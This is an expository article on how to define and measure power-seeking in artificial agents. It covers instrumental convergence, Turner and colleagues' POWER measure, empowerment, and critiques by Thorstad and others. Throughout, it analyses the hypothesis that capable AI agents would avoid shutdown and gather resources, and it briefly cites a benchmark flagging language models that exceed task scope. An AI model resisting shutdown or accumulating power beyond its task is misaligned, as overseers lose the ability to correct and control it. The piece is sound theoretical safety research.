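# Yes-or-no and graded definitions of power-seeking in artificial agents

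## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. Researchers call an agent power-seeking when it acts to put itself in a stronger position to reach its goals, for instance by gathering money or computing capacity, or by keeping anyone from switching it off. "Power" here has roughly its everyday meaning, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Most of the interest comes from AI safety, where people want to know whether very capable systems would seek power that their makers never meant them to have. Answering that question requires a definition of power-seeking. Under some existing definitions, it is a property that an agent has or lacks; under others, it is a relation between two options; and under others, it is an amount.

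Alexander Turner, who proved some of the best-known theorems on power-seeking, illustrates the difficulty with a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns it all. Turner says that the question of whether the clown gained power is ill-posed, because taking the money was power-seeking and burning it threw a great deal of power away. Someone could still sensibly answer "no" if the question is whether the clown ended up richer than he began, or "yes" if it is whether he was richer for a short time.

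### Where the interest in power comes from

Researchers usually trace the concern to two papers. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from the previous year, illustrated the point with a robot that only wants to play chess. If it is turned off, it can't play chess, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standards, and it will act to prevent that. Space, time, free energy and matter also help with almost any goal, including chess.

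The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. It is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, serve a wide range of final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) inferred from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but filing one avoids trouble that would interfere with most of a person's other goals. In this literature, an agent can likewise seek power without craving it.

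Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power as such plays little explicit role in either paper and that later researchers proposed it as a convergent goal. Power naturally covers survival, resources, information and self-improvement, since each adds to what an agent can bring about.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue whatever is useful to their goals. He grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. People who do pursue money and power do so to very different degrees. Many people hope for their monthly pay, as Thorstad does, but far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody seeks total control of humanity.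 A yes-or-no definition of power-seeking can therefore put a salaried philosopher and a would-be tyrant in the same class.

### The form of the concept and its bearer

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, reports his observation that scientific concepts have often moved from a category ("warm") through a comparison ("warmer than") to a number (a temperature of 25 degrees). Definitions of power-seeking take the same three forms. A yes-or-no definition, also called binary, classifies things as power-seeking or not. A comparative definition ranks two options by how much power they give, without measuring the difference. A graded definition assigns an amount.

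Anyone who has the amounts can compare them, and can get a yes-or-no verdict by choosing a cut-off. Going the other way is harder, because a list that ranks rooms by warmth does not include their temperatures. This does not mean that numbers are always better. Carnap wanted an explication to be exact, similar to the old concept, fruitful in stating general laws, and as simple as the other demands allow. He let fruitfulness outweigh similarity, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. His method also allows several explications of one concept, each for its own purpose. An odd verdict on the clown is therefore not enough to reject a definition of power-seeking if its defenders can show what they gain by accepting that verdict.

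Definitions also differ in the bearer, which is the kind of thing they describe as having power or being power-seeking. The bearer may be a situation, a single action, a whole course of action or an agent. This choice is separate from the choice of form, though the two are easy to confuse. Combining the four bearers with the three forms gives twelve kinds of statement, which have much the same wording in English. The amounts below are invented.

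| Bearer | Yes-or-no | Comparative | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The clown is powerful now. | He has more power with the money than without it. | Holding the money gives him 0.8 units of power. |
| Action | The theft was power-seeking. | The theft sought more power than staying at home. | The theft raised his power by 0.3. |
| Course of action | The whole episode was power-seeking. | Stealing and saving seeks more power than stealing and burning. | His power rose by 0.3 and then fell by 0.3. |
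| Agent | He is a power-seeker. | He seeks power more than his accomplice does. | He takes the power-increasing option 60 per cent of the time. |

Turner asks for a yes-or-no verdict on a course of action, but his answer is about single actions. The form of a definition and what it applies to can also vary within one piece of work. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assigns an amount, called POWER, to a situation and then uses it to compare actions. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of language models working as system administrators, raises a yes-or-no "red flag" when conduct exceeds what a task requires, then reports a rate for each model, between 0 and about 5 per cent.

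Everyday talk also blurs the distinction between having power, gaining it and seeking it. Suppose a town's mayor is about to retire. On her last day she still has power, but she is not gaining or seeking any. A councillor campaigns hard for the post and loses, so he sought power but did not gain it. The winner then falls ill, and the deputy mayor reluctantly steps in, gaining power he did not seek.

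An agent can have power at a single moment, but whether it has gained power depends on a comparison between two moments. Carnap ran into the same kind of confusion with the concept of confirmation. People say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis both when it leaves the hypothesis very probable and when it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was. Mixing the two senses helps to produce the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap admitted that he had mixed them in places in his own book.

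Turner and colleagues judge an action by the POWER that the agent can expect after taking it, so an attempt can count as power-seeking even if bad luck makes it fail. Their definition does not mention motive. Accepting the post is therefore more power-seeking for the reluctant deputy than refusing it, provided that the post leaves him better placed to achieve a range of goals. This is one way the formal concept differs from the ordinary one, in which seeking something suggests wanting it.

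### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues state their definitions within a Markov decision process (MDP). MDPs are the standard model of decision-making in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

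A simple example is a delivery robot with three states: Dock, Road and Depot. At the Dock it can wait, which keeps it there, or leave, which puts it on the Road. From the Road its only action is to drive to the Depot. The Depot is a terminal state, meaning that the robot can never leave it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The robot has a choice only at the Dock, so its fixed policies are "wait" and "leave". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. Under the "leave" policy, the trajectory is Dock, leave, Road, drive, Depot, and then Depot forever.

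A reward function gives the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. Let the Dock be worth 1 per step, the Road 0 and the Depot 3. The discount rate, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away a quarter. The value of a policy is the sum of the discounted rewards it brings:

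- waiting for ever: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- leaving at once: 1 + 0·γ + 3γ² + 3γ³ + … = 1 + 3γ²/(1 − γ)

| Discount rate γ | Value of waiting | Value of leaving | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.15 | wait |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | leave |
| 0.9 | 10 | 25.3 | leave |

The two policies tie at γ = 1/3. Below that, the robot is short-sighted and stays where it is, while above it the robot is farsighted enough to accept the Road's lower reward in order to reach the Depot. The optimal value of a state is the greatest expected discounted reward obtainable from it, which for the Dock is 2.5 at γ = 0.5.

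The word "expected" matters when outcomes depend on chance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Suppose traffic delays the robot with probability 0.1 at every step on the Road. If the robot starts at the Dock and leaves at once, the chance of exactly one delay before it arrives is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The risk of delay lowers the Dock's optimal value at γ = 0.5 from 2.5 to about 2.42.

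A state's optimal value depends on the reward function. If the Dock and the Depot exchange rewards and the traffic clears, a robot at the Depot does best to stay there, and the Depot's optimal value at γ = 0.5 drops from 6 to 2. A researcher who does not know the agent's goal can assign probabilities to many reward functions instead of choosing one. POWER is essentially an average of optimal values over this probability distribution, called a goal distribution.

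### Decision trees, lotteries and expected utility

Tarsney uses decision trees, a tool from decision theory. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, each branch at a chance node has a fixed probability, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies an action, or a random mixture of actions, for each choice node. The tree and the strategy together determine a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes.

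The clown's evening can be drawn as a small tree with invented probabilities. He first chooses between staying at home and attempting the theft. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise lands him in prison. If it succeeds, he chooses between keeping the money and burning it. The strategy "steal and keep" gives a lottery with a 0.7 chance of riches and a 0.3 chance of prison. "Steal and burn" gives a 0.7 chance of ashes and a 0.3 chance of prison, and staying at home gives a quiet night for certain.

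A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose the clown wants wealth and assigns 1 to riches, 0.5 to a quiet night, 0.3 to ashes and 0 to prison. Then stealing and keeping has an expected utility of 0.7, against 0.5 for staying at home and 0.21 for stealing and burning. A second clown, who loves a bonfire, assigns 1 to ashes and 0.3 to riches, with the other numbers unchanged, so his best option is stealing and burning, at 0.7. Both clowns steal despite their different goals, and an onlooker could not tell them apart until one of them lit the fire. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence.

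One reason to suppose that an agent maximises expected utility is Omohundro's argument that agents which don't will lose out by their own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without getting anywhere better. Tarsney doubts that arguments of this kind show that every well-optimised agent must fit the expected-utility model. He adopts it anyway, as the usual account of choosing means well, and points out that it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

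Trees and MDPs also treat time differently. The robot in the MDP collects rewards at every step and never stops, whereas an agent in one of Tarsney's trees cares only about the outcome at the end of a finite path. If the clown enjoys being rich for an hour before the fire, an MDP can attach a reward to the state of holding the money. In a tree, the modeller must include that hour in the outcome, so "burnt the money after an hour of wealth" and "burnt it at once" are different outcomes with different utilities.

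## Measuring how much power a situation gives

Turner and colleagues measure the power a situation gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have.

### Average optimal value

Suppose an agent is at a state called Start and can move to any of three terminal states: eating candy, eating chocolate or hugging a friend. Nobody knows its goal, so each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One draw might give 0.4 to Start, 0.2 to candy, 0.9 to chocolate and 0.6 to the hug. The agent then does best by choosing chocolate, which means it gets 0.4 at Start and 0.9 at every later step. With a different draw, the hug could be the best choice.

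In each draw, the agent gets the largest of three random numbers. The chance that n such numbers all fall below x is xⁿ, so the average of the largest is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1). That average is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Start is worth 1/2 on average, so the average optimal value there is 1/2 + (3/4) × γ/(1 − γ).

Turner and colleagues interpret this quantity in practical terms by considering an agent that receives one task after another from a known distribution, has as much free time as it needs between tasks, and can always get from any state to any other. The agent's best use of its free time is to go to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there for the next task.

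They still find two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. One is that it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. Suppose a lounge has an average reward of 0.9 across goals, and a crossroads has an average of 0.1. The lounge leads to one terminal state and the crossroads leads to three, all with uniform random rewards. At γ = 0.5, the average optimal value is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the lounge and 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 for the crossroads, so the lounge scores much higher even though it offers no choice.

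The other fault is that average optimal value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because more future steps count at nearly full weight. At Start, it rises from 1.25 when γ = 0.5 to 74.75 when γ = 0.99, although the agent has the same three options in both cases.

### The corrected formula

POWER removes both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for one reward function, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over the goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward, which leaves the next step's reward with weight γ, the one after that with weight γ², and so on. Dividing by γ changes these weights to 1, γ, γ², and so on. They add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step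 onwards if it acts optimally for whatever goal it turns out to have. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula is undefined, Turner and colleagues use its limit.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | POWER at any γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1 | 5 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Choice of two terminal states | 1.17 | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 |
| Choice of three (Start) | 1.25 | 7.25 | 74.75 | 3/4 |

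The lounge now gets 1/2 and the crossroads 3/4, as one would want.

### Detours and delays

The fractions in the last column apply when the agent can go straight to any of its options and stay there. Turner and colleagues also calculate the POWER of a state where the agent can either stay indefinitely or move to a neighbouring state from which it can only return. If the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step.

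On the next step it gets the better of the two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. On the step after that it is in the original state whichever plan it follows, and that state is worth 1/2 on average. The averages then repeat: 2/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Weighting them by γ gives

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is 0.611 at γ = 0.5 and approaches 7/12, or about 0.583, as γ approaches 1. The detour state is better than a dead end but worse than a free choice between two terminal states.

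The delivery robot's Dock is similar, but with a delay instead of the detour. The robot can wait there or take the Road to the Depot. The Road and the Depot each have a POWER of 1/2, since only one future is possible from either. At γ = 0.5, the robot compares the Dock's reward with an equal mixture of the Road's and the Depot's. The larger of the two averages 31/48, or about 0.646, which is the Dock's POWER. As γ approaches 1, the single step on the Road stops mattering and the Dock's POWER rises toward 2/3.

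When rewards are uniform, a forced delay moves POWER towards 1/2. If an agent must walk ℓ steps along a corridor to reach a state s, its POWER at the beginning of the corridor is (1 − γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER(s). For example, if POWER is 0.75 at Start and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.70 at the beginning of a two-step corridor leading to Start.

If an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step each way, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A farsighted agent therefore cannot lose much POWER by taking a step that it can immediately undo. The bound doesn't apply to steps that it can't immediately undo, such as burning a pile of money.

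### The two ends of the scale

With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible future has a POWER of 1/2, which is the reward it gets by luck, averaged over possible goals. This includes a permanently switched-off agent, although Turner and colleagues say in ordinary language that such an agent has no power.

The zero point is a convention, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius. If rewards run from −1 to 1 instead, the three values in the table become 0, 1/3 and 1/2, so it would be wrong to say that Start has "50 per cent more power" than a dead end. Differences can still be compared, because their ratios are the same on both scales. Going from one option to two adds twice as much POWER as going from two to three.

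The upper bound on a state's POWER is the average, over the goal distribution, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay at any state for as long as it likes. With N states and uniformly distributed rewards, the bound is N/(N + 1). The world around Start has four states, so its bound is 4/5. Start's POWER is 3/4, which is below the bound only because the agent cannot stay there.

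The bound also shows how quickly the effect of extra options shrinks. An agent that can choose freely among 100 states has a POWER of about 0.990, and one that can choose among 1,000 has about 0.999. This is reasonable if power means how well an agent can expect to do, since a typical goal gains very little from the thousandth option, but less so if power means how much the agent can change.

### Empowerment

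The second idea is the basis of an older measure, empowerment. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a measure of advantage that would work for any animal or robot without reference to a particular task. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and they thought all three were useful because they bring more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey of the work that followed, also titled *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not thought through what they would use it for.

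Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions could put into its own later sensor readings:

𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions beginning at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses n steps later. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the later reading gives about the earlier actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. This maximum is the capacity of a communication channel with the agent as the sender and its own future sensors as the receiver. The randomising is only a device for measurement, so an agent can have high empowerment while sitting still, just as it can have power without using it.

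If every action has a definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states that the agent can reach. At Start this is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and at a dead end it is 0. In the standard demonstration, an agent in a maze can move in four directions or stay put, and senses only its location. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, but many end in the same place. On an open grid the agent can reach only 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits, and walls lower this figure.

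| Terminal states to choose from | POWER (uniform rewards) | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |

In these simple cases the two measures always agree about which situation is better, but empowerment has a natural zero and no ceiling.

Chance also affects empowerment and POWER differently. Suppose an agent chooses between two terminal states and ends up in the one it didn't choose 10 per cent of the time. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, a loss of almost half. POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.633, a fifth of the way to the dead-end value of 0.5. If the agent ends up in the wrong state half the time, both measures fall to their dead-end values.

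Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can sense. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon can see that a patient is able to make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. POWER counts influence whether or not the agent can sense it, because the rewards in an MDP depend on the state itself.

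### Cases where empowerment goes wrong

Anyone who uses empowerment must choose the horizon n, the number of steps after which to look at the result. Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent cares about the future. They give examples in which looking at only one moment leads to odd conclusions.

Empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps, n, is odd or even. A minimal example is a hub with two side rooms, each of which opens only onto the hub. An agent that starts at the hub can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it is certain to be back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as n grows. The hub has the same POWER as the detour state, and this value approaches 7/12 as the discount rate γ approaches 1.

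Their other example compares two states that differ in how earlier choices restrict later ones. In a simplified version, two tourists each choose to have lunch by the sea or in the hills, then go to dinner at a harbour or on a farm and stay there permanently. The first is on a package tour, where lunch by the sea leads to the harbour and lunch in the hills leads to the farm. The second is travelling independently and can follow either lunch with either dinner, so she clearly has more control over her day. Yet each tourist has two possible places to be at lunchtime and two at any later time, so both have an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon.

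The two tourists have different POWER. At γ = 0.5, lunch and the endless dinner count equally. The independent traveller gets the better lunch and the better dinner, for an average of 2/3. The package tourist can only pick the better lunch-and-dinner combination, for an average of 37/60, or about 0.617.

An earlier version of the paper considers adding up empowerment over all horizons, discounting later ones. This cannot work for the tourists, whose empowerment figures are the same at every horizon. In the current version, Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment "can be adjusted to account for these cases", perhaps by measuring the effect of actions on whole trajectories. They prefer POWER for MDPs because it uses optimal value directly.

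The adjustment was available from the start, since Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that the sequence of all the sensor readings could replace the last one. The counterexamples are therefore objections to a common way of using empowerment, not to the general idea. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) both still define the measure by a single later state, although the second mentions sequences as a possible generalisation.

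### Empowerment over whole trajectories

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a definition that does cover sequences:

𝔈 = max I(A from step a to step b → O from step c to step d)

A stands for the agent's actions and O for its observations, and the researcher chooses the time interval for each. The arrow marks directed information, which measures at each step how much information the actions so far give about the new observation, beyond what the earlier observations gave. The maximum is over a set of possible agents, which may react to what they observe. A researcher can represent limits on an agent's body, memory or computing power by leaving some agents out of the set.

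This definition gives the right answer for the tourists if both stretches cover the whole day. Lunch contributes 1 bit for each of them. Dinner adds another bit for the independent traveller, for a total of 2 bits. It adds nothing for the package tourist, whose total stays at 1 bit, because the choice of lunch has already determined dinner.

The hub is harder to measure because every return to it allows another choice, so the number of possible trajectories keeps doubling. Empowerment no longer jumps between 0 and 1, but it grows without limit as the period gets longer. Dividing it by the number of steps would make it settle at half a bit per step. The same division would not work for Start, where the agent chooses once among three permanent outcomes. Dividing Start's 1.58 bits by an ever larger number of steps would bring its score towards zero, the same as a dead end.

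Counting trajectories can also reverse POWER's ranking. Over three steps, an agent at the detour state has five possible trajectories, or 2.32 bits, because it can cross to the neighbour and back at different times. An agent with a single choice between two terminal states has two trajectories, or 1 bit. POWER ranks the single choice higher because the agent can stay in the better state permanently, while trajectory-based empowerment ranks the detour state higher because it allows more trajectories. The newer definitions of empowerment can therefore address the comparison that Turner and colleagues used against it, but they do not measure how well an agent can achieve its goals.

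Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. They study how much power a human has when a robot controls which of the human's actions work, and they also use whole trajectories over a fixed number of steps. Their example has four goals, seven switches unrelated to the goals, and three steps. If the robot lets only the switches work, the human has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven or do nothing), which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits, but no goal is attainable. If the robot blocks the switches and opens the way to the goals, every goal is attainable. The human can then go to any of the four at any of the three steps, or never go, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore more than 5 bits higher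 when only the useless switches work.

POWER can also be affected by this. If every state of the world has a uniform random reward, some goals are about the switches. A very farsighted human with working switches could settle on the best of their 128 settings, for a POWER of 128/129, or 0.992. With the goals open instead, the human could choose among the four goals and staying put, for a POWER of 5/6, or 0.833. The open goals rank higher if the goal distribution gives the switches little enough weight. If only the four goals carry reward, for example, the switches have a POWER of 0 and the open goals 4/5. A researcher can thus specify which outcomes matter by choosing the goal distribution. The nearest equivalent for empowerment is the choice of sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a sensor that picks out the parts of the state that the agent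 wants to control. A sensor that ignored the switches would reduce their empowerment from 9 bits to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in simulations where every outcome was a possible goal, so none was irrelevant. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the human had eight actions, each leading by chance to one of five outcomes. They ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with the human's average chance of attaining a goal. POWER would give the same ranking as this score if one outcome, picked at random, were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order.

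## What the amount of power depends on

A state's POWER is defined only after someone specifies how much the agent cares about the future, which goals it might have, what counts as a separate state, and how good the agent is at finding plans. Changing any of these can change how much POWER a state has and which of two states has more.

### Time preference

An earlier version of the paper by Turner and colleagues compares two states, here called Early and Late. At Early, the agent chooses straight away between two terminal states. At Late, it must first pass through a junction, but it can then choose among three. All rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

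Early has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount rate. Late is like the corridor described earlier, with a single step of delay. The junction's average reward of 1/2 has weight 1 − γ, and the average of 3/4 from the choice of three has weight γ, so

POWER(Late) = (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This is greater than 2/3 when γ is greater than 2/3.

| Discount rate γ | POWER of Early | POWER of Late |
|---|---|---|
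| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

Extra options cannot always make up for the wait. Even if the junction led to an unlimited number of terminal states, Late's POWER would only approach 1/2 + γ/2, which is below 2/3 whenever γ is below 1/3. A longer wait also requires a higher γ. If the agent had to pass through ten states before choosing among the three, γ would have to exceed 0.96 for Late to have the higher POWER.

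In an everyday example from Turner, two roommates can't agree on which ice cream shop to visit today or where to live next year, so one chooses the shop and the other chooses the home. The one who chooses the shop gains short-term power, and the other gains long-term power. To put numbers on this, suppose there are three shops and three homes, all with uniform random rewards, and treat the ice cream as the next step and the home as every step after it. Choosing the shop then gives a POWER of 3/4 − γ/4, and choosing the home gives 1/2 + γ/4. For a roommate with γ = 0.1, the shop gives 0.725 and the home gives 0.525. For a roommate with γ = 0.9, these figures are reversed. If the impatient roommate picks the shop and the patient one picks the home, each therefore gets the choice that gives more power at their own discount rate.

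A discount rate also means little unless we know how long a step is. An agent with γ = 0.9 per day has a γ of about 0.04 per month. Late gives this agent more POWER than Early if each step takes a day, but less if each step takes a month.

### The goal distribution

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently (Off) or enter a workshop (Workshop). In the workshop, it can idle for any length of time or leave for a permanent job painting or a permanent job repairing. It can never return to an earlier state. With uniform rewards, Off has a POWER of 1/2, and Workshop, which has three possible futures, has a POWER of 3/4.

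Now suppose the robot is certain to have a goal that gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. Off then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and Workshop has 0, because the robot cannot reach Off from there. Turner and colleagues point out that the shutdown state in their main example has maximal POWER under a distribution of this kind, so they have to explain in what sense shutdown gives an agent less power.

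They answer this by considering every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. They call the set of all rearranged versions of a distribution its orbit. The orbit of the robot's goal has five members, since the reward of 1 could go to any of the five states.

| The only state with a reward | POWER of Off | POWER of Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 1 | 0 |
| Workshop | 0 | 1 |
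| Painting | 0 | 1 |
| Repairing | 0 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. Workshop wins by three votes to one, with one abstention. In general, they say that state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ "for most" distributions if every distribution D satisfies

(number of members of D's orbit for which s has more POWER than s′) ≥ (number for which s has less)

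This has to hold for every D, so starting from a different distribution cannot overturn the result. If the robot's five states have five different known rewards, for example, the orbit has 5! = 120 members. Off has more POWER only when its reward is the highest of the four that matter, which happens in 30 members, and Workshop has more in the other 90. If all five rewards are equal, the orbit has one member and neither state has more POWER in it, so the count is 0 to 0, which also satisfies the definition. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, as in the uniform case, rearranging them doesn't change the distribution, so the orbit again has one member and "for most" becomes an ordinary inequality, such as 3/4 ≥ 1/2.

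Proposition 6.6 of the paper gives a condition under which one state has at least as much POWER as another for most distributions. Roughly, the first state must offer all the second state's options under different labels. To define this exactly, Turner and colleagues list the agent's discounted visits to each state under each policy. A robot that idles in the workshop makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to Workshop and none to any other state, while a robot that is off makes 1/(1 − γ) to Off. Swapping the labels "Off" and "Workshop" turns the only list available from Off into one of the three available from Workshop, so Workshop's set contains a copy of Off's. The copy may leave out options that no goal makes strictly best, such as alternating forever between two states when the agent could stay in either.

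The proof pairs up members of an orbit. If Off has more POWER for one member, swapping the rewards of Off and Workshop gives another member for which Workshop has more. No two members turn into the same one, so Workshop has more POWER for at least as many members of the orbit as Off does. The argument works at every discount rate.

The condition is hard to satisfy. Early and Late don't meet it, for example, because an agent at Late spends a step at the junction, and no relabelling removes that step. A separate result covers γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts, and ranks Late at least as high as Early for most distributions.

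Turner and colleagues also warn that these rankings hold only for one pair of states at a time. Suppose three rooms lead to one, two and three terminal states respectively, and all six terminal states have different rewards. The two-option room has more POWER than the one-option room in 2/3 of permutations, and the three-option room has more than the two-option room in 3/5. But both are true at once in only 1/3 of permutations.

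Counting over orbits turns a graded measure into a comparative one. The result "90 to 30" is a count of goals, not a measure of how much more POWER the robot has in the workshop. Calculating that amount still requires choosing a particular goal distribution.

### What counting permutations assumes

A count gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, since AI designers usually try to write a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

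Thorstad argues that permutations are weak evidence of how actual agents will behave. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values gives the preferences of someone who likes robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, the vast majority of permutations favour crime, yet he is hardly more likely to be a criminal. Likewise, he argues, an agent that prefers shutting down to harming people need not owe its values to luck if it has a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonable training.

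Turner himself has raised a related problem. In practice, rewards depend on a few observable features, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats, and most permutations of such a reward function would be a jumble that nobody would specify. Limiting the count to plausible goals can change the result. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates on a map, and it can end up either at (1, 1) or at (−1, −1). The agent does better at (1, 1) if both weights are positive and at (−1, −1) if both are negative. Swapping the weights doesn't change which place is better in either case, so under the definition, neither place is better for most goals.

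These objections concern the step from a count to a probability. The count still provides information about the environment. Workshop is better for several unrelated kinds of goal, whereas Off is better only for goals that specifically favour being off. But how likely an agent is to have any of these goals depends on how people build and train it.

### The description of states

One reader of Turner's online posts objected that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about what to include in a state. Suppose a student records every action she takes in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because the blog entries differ. If the student always has the same number of available actions, the states form an endlessly branching tree that looks the same from every point. With independent and identically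 distributed rewards, every state then has the same POWER.

It would be a serious fault in a measure of power if the result depended on whether the state includes a record of the agent's actions. Imagine a president and a prisoner who each say "yes" or "no" once a minute, where only the president's answers affect the world. If the state doesn't record the answers, the prisoner has only one possible future and a POWER of 1/2. If the state includes a transcript, both of them choose between two new states every minute, and their POWER is equal.

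Turner says he used to accept the objection but now thinks it is wrong. Engineers decide what information an agent receives and what actions it can take, and these two encodings, together with the environment's behaviour, determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, for instance, the state might be the game screen, and being caught by the red ghost leads to a single "game over" screen. Turner argues that describing this screen as 5 googolplex different states makes a false factual claim about the encoding. He accepts that if the claim were true, most goals would favour being caught, because the agent would have so many outcomes to choose from.

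Thorstad uses a similar example against the argument that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the agent can also stay in any of Dreamland's states, four ways of counting sheep are enough to give it a POWER of 4/5 with uniform rewards, which is more than the workshop's 3/4.

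Thorstad sees two possible responses for defenders of the theorems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could make agents harmless by telling them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. He has some sympathy with this second response, but accepting it means no longer drawing conclusions from the number of states.

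Another reader told Turner that he had only moved the arbitrary choice from the model to the encoding. An engineer could describe Pac-Man with just three states (the start, being caught, and surviving), and being caught would then have the same POWER as surviving. This reader thought the problem was limited in practice. Engineers want good performance, which rules out very crude encodings, and simplicity, which rules out huge numbers of pointless states. The encodings in between probably lead to the same conclusions about power in most cases. Turner answered that he had never claimed there was one correct encoding. To predict what future agents will do, a forecaster needs beliefs about which encodings engineers will use and which rewards they will choose for each.

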